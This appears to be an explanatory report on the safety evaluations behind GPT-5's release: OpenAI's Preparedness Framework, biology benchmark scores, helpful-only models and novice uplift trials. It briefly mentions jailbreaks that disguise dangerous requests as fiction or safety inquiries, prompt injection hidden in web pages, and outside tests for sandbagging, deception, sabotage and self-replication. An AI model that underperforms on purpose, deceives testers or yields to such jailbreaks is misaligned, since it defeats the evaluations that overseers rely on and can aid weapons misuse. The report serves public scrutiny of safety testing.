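# The safety evaluations behind GPT-5's release to all ChatGPT users

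## What OpenAI released and the rules it had to meet

The American company OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 is a family of large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. Most people use it in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, while software developers connect their own programs to it through an interface called an API. On release day OpenAI also published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document that reports how the company tested the model for safety and which safeguards it added. It is the main public record of what OpenAI knew before launch. OpenAI added a section on the model's written reasoning to the online version on 24 April 2026, so those results were not part of the public case for release.

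OpenAI released GPT-5 to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team tiers at the same time and promised it to Enterprise and Education customers the following week, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Launch of GPT-5 Model Across All Tiers* (2025). On the eve of the release, chief executive Sam Altman told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was promoting the product, but expertise in any topic would include virology, which is a safety concern.

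### The models and the router

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is several models behind one text box. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, answers the harder ones. A router chooses between them for each message based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on data from real use, including when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness.

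Until then, ChatGPT users had picked a model from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the end of that choice as a convenience. VentureBeat reported that only Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could still select older models, and only for 60 days. Free users got the same system as everyone else, including gpt-5-thinking, until they reached usage limits and were switched to smaller "mini" models.

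| GPT-5 model | Predecessor | Role |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Fast model for most ChatGPT questions |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Smaller version of gpt-5-main |
| gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI o3 | Reasoning model for harder questions |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | OpenAI o4-mini | Smaller reasoning model |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers |
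| gpt-5-thinking-pro | OpenAI o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking on a setting that runs extra computation in parallel |

In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" means the whole system, including the router, but a developer who requests "gpt-5" through the API gets only the reasoning model.

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, in which it can try several strategies and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI trains models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The extra writing takes time, which is why a router is useful. Safety testers can also read the chain of thought, which sometimes contains reasoning about deceiving the user or about being in a test. Most of the safety testing was on gpt-5-thinking, the more capable of the two main models.

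### How testers examine a model that refuses

OpenAI trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. To test for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI therefore also builds a helpful-only model, a version with the refusals trained out, and asks it the dangerous questions. A high score on these tests does not mean that a ChatGPT user could have gotten the same answers.

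Attackers try to close the gap between the two. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers it was trained to withhold, for example by disguising a request as fiction or as a safety officer's inquiry. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because building a weapon takes many answers over weeks or months. In red teaming, people deliberately attack the system to find such weaknesses before malicious users do.

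### The Preparedness Framework as a procedure

GPT-5 had to meet OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy the company adopted voluntarily. OpenAI issued the first version in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, less than four months before it released GPT-5. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applied to this release.

The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other OpenAI policies cover lesser harms, including most of what can go wrong between a chatbot and a single user. Among severe harms, OpenAI most closely follows those from three Tracked Categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable,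 severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, which it considers too immature to measure rigorously or dangerous mainly in combination with something else. The list contains long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so a worrying result in one of them could not block a release by itself, whereas one in biology could. The GPT-5 system card lists the outside tests for deception under sandbagging.

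Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

In biology, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Novices include "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person would have had anyway, which testers usually call uplift. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model can therefore reach High without being better than its predecessor, and many of the tests of GPT-5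 compared it with o3.

A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new pathogen in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. A model also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". OpenAI's rules then require it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

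A model meets the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. To meet the High threshold in self-improvement, it must help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

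The procedure starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It may add "deep dives" such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies or assessments by outsiders. OpenAI compiles the results into a Capabilities Report, which no outside body has to countersign.

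The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. It weighs test scores alongside other evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The SAG then recommends deployment, requests more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release. For GPT-5, the SAG recommended treating gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary of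 that Safeguards Report, withholding details that might help attackers.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, who makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, and may act without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

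### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI may deploy a High model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For misuse by people, OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three arguments. The robustness argument is that users cannot get the dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. The usage monitoring argument is that OpenAI catches the misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale. The trust-based access argument is that OpenAI limits the model to people who will not misuse it. Because OpenAI released GPT-5 to every free ChatGPT account, its case for that release had to rest on robustness and monitoring.

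OpenAI also commits to setting an efficacy threshold, or minimum performance level, for each safeguard, but it publishes no thresholds in the framework. In the appendix, it suggests possible measures, such as how much effort a red teamer needs to succeed or how quickly OpenAI patches a known jailbreak, but describes them as illustrations. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports how the safeguards scored but does not say which scores would have counted as failure. The internal report may contain the thresholds, but outsiders cannot check the decision against them.

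OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog site AI Lab Watch disagreed, calling the standard "super vague" because it would be the right condition for any dangerous capability, and so doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. The biology threshold is similarly vague, since it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. These objections are hard to answer given the wording.

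OpenAI treats its capability test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or tools might draw more out of it later. But Stein-Perlman points out that a decision to release needs an upper bound. One way to get one is to add a safety margin to the measured score, but the framework contains no such margin. OpenAI did treat gpt-5-thinking as High without waiting for tests to show clearly that it was. This precaution gives some of the same protection, but OpenAI decides when to apply it.

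The 2025 version also dropped the 2023 promise that qualified independent third parties would audit the evaluations. Instead, outsiders test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it. Stein-Perlman calls this "weaker but more honest", arguing that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. Stein-Perlman also considers the new method of verifying safeguards an improvement. OpenAI had previously planned to repeat the capability tests on the protected model, which mostly shows that the model refuses straightforward requests. The new version calls for testing each safeguard directly.

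Some critics thought the rewrite loosened OpenAI's limits on what it would release. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", and that the changes split safety experts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion as a category and demoted autonomy to a research topic. But he concluded that the rule for High models worked much as before, because the earlier version also let OpenAI use safeguards to bring a model's risk down to medium. The older policy would therefore not necessarily have prevented GPT-5's release. The more important disagreement is over whether layered safeguards hold up under attack. Mowshowitz doubts that they do and expects them mainly to buy time.

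Stein-Perlman is less worried about misuse of models that a company serves from its own computers, because the company can withdraw such a model and small incidents will probably come to light before large ones. This argument is reasonable when applied to hacking but weaker for biology, where the first successful misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI tracks the biology category on the assumption that the damage would be immediate or irreversible.

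In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind the people they apply to. They found that it requests evaluations but does not require any, and that it allows the chief executive to overrule every safety recommendation. Part of this is true of any voluntary policy, and the board's formal power to reverse a decision is a check, but Coggins and colleagues are right that the board doesn't have to use it. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in its published reasons for releasing GPT-5.

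A year later, OpenAI found the framework too narrow and announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The announcement followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The new safeguards cover training and internal testing, which the 2025 version regulates only lightly for models below the Critical level.

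### Who tested GPT-5

OpenAI ran its own tests in all three Tracked Categories, as well as tests for deception, disallowed content, factual errors and other everyday failures. It also brought in more than 400 external testers and experts, who put in over 5,000 hours of red teaming. The main outside contributions were these:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested knowledge of virology and molecular biology, and the ability to carry out biological design tasks.
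- Pattern Labs, an AI security company, tested offensive hacking skills.
- METR, a research nonprofit, assessed autonomy: whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage it or mislead researchers, or replicate itself outside human control.
- Apollo Research tested for covert and deceptive actions.
- Microsoft's AI Red Team covered 18 areas of harm, from malware to emotional dependency.
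- FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of the API.
- Gray Swan ran an open jailbreaking campaign on bioweapons questions and a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.
- Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards.
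- Recruited specialists worked in separate groups: 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security probed the planning of violent attacks, and biologists with or studying for doctorates tried to extract help with biological weapons.

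## How much the model knew about dangerous biology

OpenAI published scores from five biology tests of its own and a summary of SecureBio's outside assessment. Nearly all of this evidence suggests that the model was about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without treating it as High. OpenAI reported no separate chemistry scores, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses the biology results to set the level for both.

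Most of the tests cover practical laboratory work. Textbooks teach the theory of virology, but experiments fail for reasons that textbooks leave out and scientists learn to recognise through experience. This is called tacit knowledge, and a novice's lack of it is one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* (2025) explains that the organisation built its virology test around failed experiments because exam-style questions miss what researchers pick up "in lab meetings and hallway conversations".

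### OpenAI's five tests

| Test | Who wrote it | Human comparison | gpt-5-thinking's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | None given | Helpful-only version could handle all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Median expert 22.1% | Above the median expert |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% | Below both |
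| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two, and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists with doctorates, for OpenAI | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Best of the models tested, one point above o3 |

The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking "seems to be able to synthesize biorisk-related information" at every stage. However, o3 could already do this, and OpenAI's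 *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) had warned that the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that models were scoring too well for it to distinguish between them.

The virology set contains 350 questions, kept out of the training data, about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI had previously used a version with one correct answer per question. Even GPT-4o, the fast model's predecessor, beat the average human score of 40% on that version. On SecureBio's advice, OpenAI switched to a harder version in which the test-taker must select every correct statement. Every model OpenAI plotted still scored above the median expert's 22.1%.

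That baseline is a strong one because the experts had internet access and answered questions only in their own sub-areas, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the same benchmark, o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. The virologists scored low partly because missing one correct statement made the whole answer wrong, but the models were marked the same way and did much better.

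The models looked weakest on ProtocolQA. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote the original multiple-choice questions by introducing a serious error into published laboratory procedures. Each question describes the failed result, and the model has to find the fix. OpenAI made 108 of the questions harder by removing the answer options. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test, and their median score was 42%. Every model, including gpt-5-thinking, scored below that. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, came closest.

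There was no such gap in April, when OpenAI reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with web browsing, one point above the median scientist. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the score fell after OpenAI did more to remove cases where the model could have found the answers online. The correction was reasonable, but it shows how little separated o3 from the median scientist, since one point on a set of 108 questions is about one question.

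The tacit-knowledge set consists of multiple-choice questions, some meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field and others to anyone who has not tried the procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the set, so the models could not have memorised the answers. All the models scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. GPT-5 scored slightly below the older o3, which had the highest score.

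OpenAI did not report TroubleshootingBench results when it released o3 or ChatGPT agent. For the test, scientists in virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about subtle mistakes in each procedure, and other experts reviewed their work. Twelve other scientists with doctorates then took the test. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, roughly the score of the third-best person. With so few people taking the test, the threshold could easily have been several points higher or lower.

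The new model's one-point lead over o3 on this test amounts to one or two questions out of 156. OpenAI also cautions that its error margins can be too narrow on small test sets. They reflect how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions, but not how much its score would change with different ones.

Across the five tests, the model showed more practical knowledge than most specialists on some question sets and less than the median specialist on another. Format may explain part of the difference. The models beat strong human baselines on both multiple-choice sets, while ProtocolQA required them to produce the fix themselves, which is closer to what a person with a failed experiment would need. OpenAI also used the median expert as the baseline for two tests and the 80th percentile for two others, without explaining why, so "above the expert baseline" does not mean the same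 thing in every row.

### SecureBio's assessment

SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking through the API on five question sets, ten times each, and compared it with o3 and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI based its virology set on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses of particular concern, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods. World-Class Biology consists of open questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, according to SecureBio's 2026 assessment of a later model, GPT-5.5. The scores below are average percentages.

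| Model | VCT | VCT, text only | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, 13 July | 41.4 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking helpful-only, 26 July | 37.7 | 40.6 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 46.6 |
| o3 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 58.3 | 49.2 | 44.1 |
| o3 helpful-only | – | 40.4 | 46.0 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | 45.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 37.4 |
| Human experts | 22.6 | – | 30.8 | 32.4 | – |

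The ordinary gpt-5-thinking scored within about five points of o3 on every set, ahead on two and behind on three. Both scored well above the human experts, who were given questions chosen to suit their expertise. xAI's Grok 4 was in the same range. These comparisons don't settle whether gpt-5-thinking counted as High, because that is judged against the tools available in 2021.

The models rarely refused these questions, so an ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking showed this much knowledge without a jailbreak. Picking correct statements from a list is very different from guiding someone through an experiment, though. The ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tasks, which required planning, design or computer code, so SecureBio could measure ability on those tasks only with the helpful-only version.

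The new model was also close to its predecessor on these tasks. On a DNA design task, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 out of 1, against 1.000 for the helpful-only o3. On a harder version with an added constraint, it scored 0.579 against o3's 0.493. On a long virology design task, it scored 0.825 against o3's 0.830. It did worst at writing instructions for a laboratory robot, scoring 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. SecureBio considered the model substantially better than experienced humans overall, but the robot task shows that it could not yet reliably automate the physical work.

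SecureBio's specialists also questioned the models by hand on selected hazardous topics and again found the helpful-only versions broadly similar in capability. They related each part of the assessment to OpenAI's internal analysis of the steps towards an attack. That analysis would help in judging which scores matter most, but OpenAI did not publish it. OpenAI also published no scores from the biological and chemical tests by the American and British government institutes.

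### Why the unrestricted version scored lower

The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on human pathogens, much lower than the ordinary version's 53.7%, though one would expect it to do at least as well. It also scored about four points lower on the full virology test and five points lower on the text-only version. The two models scored nearly the same on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

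Refusals can't explain the gap, since they were rare on these tests and a helpful-only model should refuse less anyway. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the difference on human pathogens is about eight times the typical chance difference between two such averages (the standard error), given the variation SecureBio reported across its ten runs.

The two versions also came from different checkpoints, or snapshots saved during training. The ordinary version dated from 13 July and the helpful-only one from 26 July. Later training could have changed the scores, but o3 showed a similar pattern. Its helpful-only version scored 46.0% on human pathogens, against 58.3% for the ordinary one, and scored eight points lower on molecular biology. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a more likely cause is the way it makes helpful-only models. Training a model to stop refusing may damage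 other skills, or the helpful-only version may miss some of the training that improves the ordinary one.

The helpful-only models may know as much biology but be worse at selecting exactly the right set of statements, which every test with a large loss required. Neither model did much worse on World-Class Biology, which requires written answers, and o3's helpful-only version did slightly better. But this explanation doesn't fit every result either, because the gpt-5-thinking versions scored about the same on the molecular biology test, which SecureBio modelled on its virology test.

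Whatever its cause, the gap casts doubt on the claim that OpenAI measured the model's full ability. The method in OpenAI's framework works only if the unrestricted version is at least as capable as the one users receive. On human pathogens the unrestricted version was less capable, so an attacker who got past the ordinary model's refusals might have reached a better-informed system than the one SecureBio used for the design tasks.

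The comparison with o3 is fairly reliable, because both helpful-only models seem to have had a similar handicap. Comparisons with human experts and estimates of how far the model was from a fixed threshold are less reliable. For the question sets, a cautious reader can use the higher of the two scores. This isn't possible for the long tasks, because only the helpful-only version gave answers, and nobody knows how many points to add to its scores.

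A better-designed comparison would use two versions of the same checkpoint, as SecureBio did a year later. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received a checkpoint that OpenAI described as representative of the launch model, and a helpful-only version of it. For GPT-5, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the final rounds of safety evaluations used the released version. OpenAI does not say whether SecureBio's assessment also used that version, and both GPT-5 checkpoints SecureBio used were at least 12 days old at launch.

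Zach Stein-Perlman, the AI Lab Watch writer who criticised the framework, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies often get less out of their models in testing than determined users could, for example because they withhold tools or allow only one attempt. His most striking examples concern hacking and AI research, and several come from other companies, so they do not establish how large the shortfall was in OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI did take some precautions with GPT-5. It let the model give the longest answers it had been trained to give, and because the model was so near the High threshold, it also ran the biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, the setting with extra computation. SecureBio's table is more direct evidence of a shortfall.

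### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High without claiming that the model had crossed that threshold. It wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the model "remains on the cusp" of this ability. It chose the High designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might be more capable.

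OpenAI had described o3 in almost the same words. In April it wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. Yet the Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach High. OpenAI said o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the added risk limited because experts already know a great deal. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

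The first was ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July. OpenAI again said that it had no definitive evidence, but gave a different reason for caution. The agent was a small improvement on models already near the threshold, and several small improvements could together take a model past it, even if none looked important alone. This reasoning is sensible, because comparing each model only to the last one can miss gradual progress.

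OpenAI also had some evidence that the agent was an improvement. The agent scored highest on ProtocolQA, though not on virology. In SecureBio's test of ten World-Class Biology questions that depend on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. That comparison was biased towards the agent, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. SecureBio's testers also found that the agent was better than earlier models at combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single request.

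Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a ten-point scale and thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience. But they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Specialists from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security, tested whether the agent could help design new biological threats and found that it offered no significant help beyond existing resources. OpenAI did not report repeating either exercise with gpt-5-thinking. It therefore published less expert judgement about GPT-5 than about the agent, and no comparable sign that GPT-5 had progressed beyond o3.

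Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the agent's designation as a precaution, writing that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. He argued that materials are less of a barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. If he is right, waiting for proof of uplift would be a poor policy, because that proof might come from an attack.

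The same reasoning supports the decision on GPT-5. Safeguards in place from the first day also cover later updates, so OpenAI would not have to notice exactly when a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI was right to expect further progress. In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% on the virology test, above every human expert who had taken it and more than ten points above gpt-5-thinking. The precaution was also easier to take by August, because OpenAI could reuse the monitoring models it had built for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier.

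Stein-Perlman's criticism of OpenAI's o3 evaluations, written before either High designation, suggests a less favorable reading. He pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it translated test scores into uplift or what results would change its mind. He slightly overstated o3's performance when he said it matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests, since it stayed below the consensus score on two of them. But his main point still applies to GPT-5. OpenAI gave an indicative threshold for only one of the five biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, and did not say how a result above or below it would affect the decision.

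AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) accepts that the agent might be dangerous in biology but argues that OpenAI had never ruled this out for o3 either. That objection is stronger for GPT-5 because SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking and o3 so similar. If being "on the cusp" was reason enough for full safeguards on GPT-5 in August, it was hard to justify not applying them to o3 in April. OpenAI had put what it called "significant mitigations" on o3 but had not prepared the Safeguards Report that a High designation requires.

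The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Treating gpt-5-thinking as High was the safer choice, and OpenAI made it without a test result that required it. But similar scores had led to opposite decisions four months apart, so OpenAI cannot have decided on the scores alone. Writing about their own work, SecureBio's leaders call it an "open question" how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, in *SecureBio AI*). These tests measured what the model could do by itself, but the High threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, and measuring that requires trials with human novices.

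## Whether the model could help a novice

To measure how much a model helps novices, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card relies instead on a trial the company had run on ChatGPT agent.

### From a correct answer to a working experiment

An expert who writes a troubleshooting question makes it easier for the model to answer by describing the experiment in the right technical terms, including the details that matter and making clear that something went wrong. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice the problem, then describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and carry out the advice by hand. If they fail at any of these steps, the model's knowledge is of little use to them.

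Wrong answers also do more damage to novices, who may spend weeks on a bad suggestion that a trained scientist could discard. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI expected inexperienced users to still need laboratory skills and critical judgement. They thought "the real threat comes when a resourceful novice is willing to persist".

Question sets can also understate the danger. Most allow the model only one answer, but a real user can ask follow-up questions, send photographs and compare several models over many weeks. AI systems began to outscore biologists on benchmarks in early 2025. It was still unclear how much this would help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, according to an essay by a senior author of the laboratory trial described below (METR, 2026).

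### OpenAI's trial with ChatGPT agent

OpenAI ran its trial in two waves. Experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety tried out the method first. A vendor then recruited contractors who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. One quiz was about producing abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, with partial credit for specific and complete answers.

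| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference in points | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 | about −3 to +15 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 | about −13 to +11 |

OpenAI published the averages and their margins but not the intervals in the last column, which are calculated from them. For two independent groups, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For abrin this is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or about 9 points, and for anthrax it is √(7.4² + 9.7²), or about 12 points. Both intervals include zero, so neither quiz shows that the agent helped. But the abrin interval also includes a gain of almost 15 points, which would have raised the average score by a third.

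OpenAI had chosen the number of participants to detect a large effect, a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The published margins and group sizes imply standard deviations of about 23 points on the abrin quiz and 27 on the anthrax quiz, so an effect of 0.6 would have been a gain of about 14 points on abrin and 16 on anthrax. The observed effects were about 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

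The company then tested whether the true effect was greater than 0.6. A p-value near zero would have been evidence that it was. OpenAI got 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax and described both results as non-significant. These p-values are more informative than many non-significant results, which mean only that a study was too small to tell. In a one-sided test, a p-value of 0.95 for "greater than 0.6" corresponds to 0.05 for "less than 0.6". The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect on the abrin quiz and strong evidence against one on the anthrax quiz. Both results are still compatible with a small or moderate effect, such as a d of 0.3.

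OpenAI was inconsistent about how much the trial showed. It first described the trial as "some additional reassurance" and an imperfect proxy for real conditions. Later in the same document, it argued that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous help from many harmless-looking requests. Its evidence was that novices in the trial "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is true only if "significant" means statistically significant.

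The abrin scores also varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. This could mean that the agent helped some people a great deal and hindered others. For security, a few very successful participants matter more than the average. But the anthrax scores do not show this pattern, and OpenAI did not publish the individual results that would show whether the agent had this effect.

A more basic problem is that the participants used a pre-release version of the agent that still refused dangerous requests. OpenAI reported the trial as a test of its safeguards, and the design makes sense for that purpose. Measuring the agent's full ability to help would have required giving participants a helpful-only version.

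The quizzes also differed greatly from the attack that most concerned OpenAI. The company's analysis of the steps towards an attack assumed that someone trying to obtain or modify a known respiratory virus would need the model's help for weeks or months. The quizzes lasted an hour each, concerned a toxin and a bacterium, and involved no laboratory work. The trial is still useful evidence about GPT-5's knowledge to some extent, since the agent was probably at least as good at biology as GPT-5. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5's refusals, because GPT-5 was a different model with its own safety training.

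### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Better evidence came six months after the release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial in which novices spent eight weeks doing real laboratory work. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial.

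The tasks were modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and produce a harmless virus. The study also included a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

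The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

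The models available at the start included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants got GPT-5 on the day of its release, day 28 of the 39-day trial, so they had it for less than a third of that time. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Hong and colleagues do not describe them as helpful-only versions, but refusals should have mattered less here because the tasks were harmless.

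| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers chose success at all three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the nonprofit Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this.

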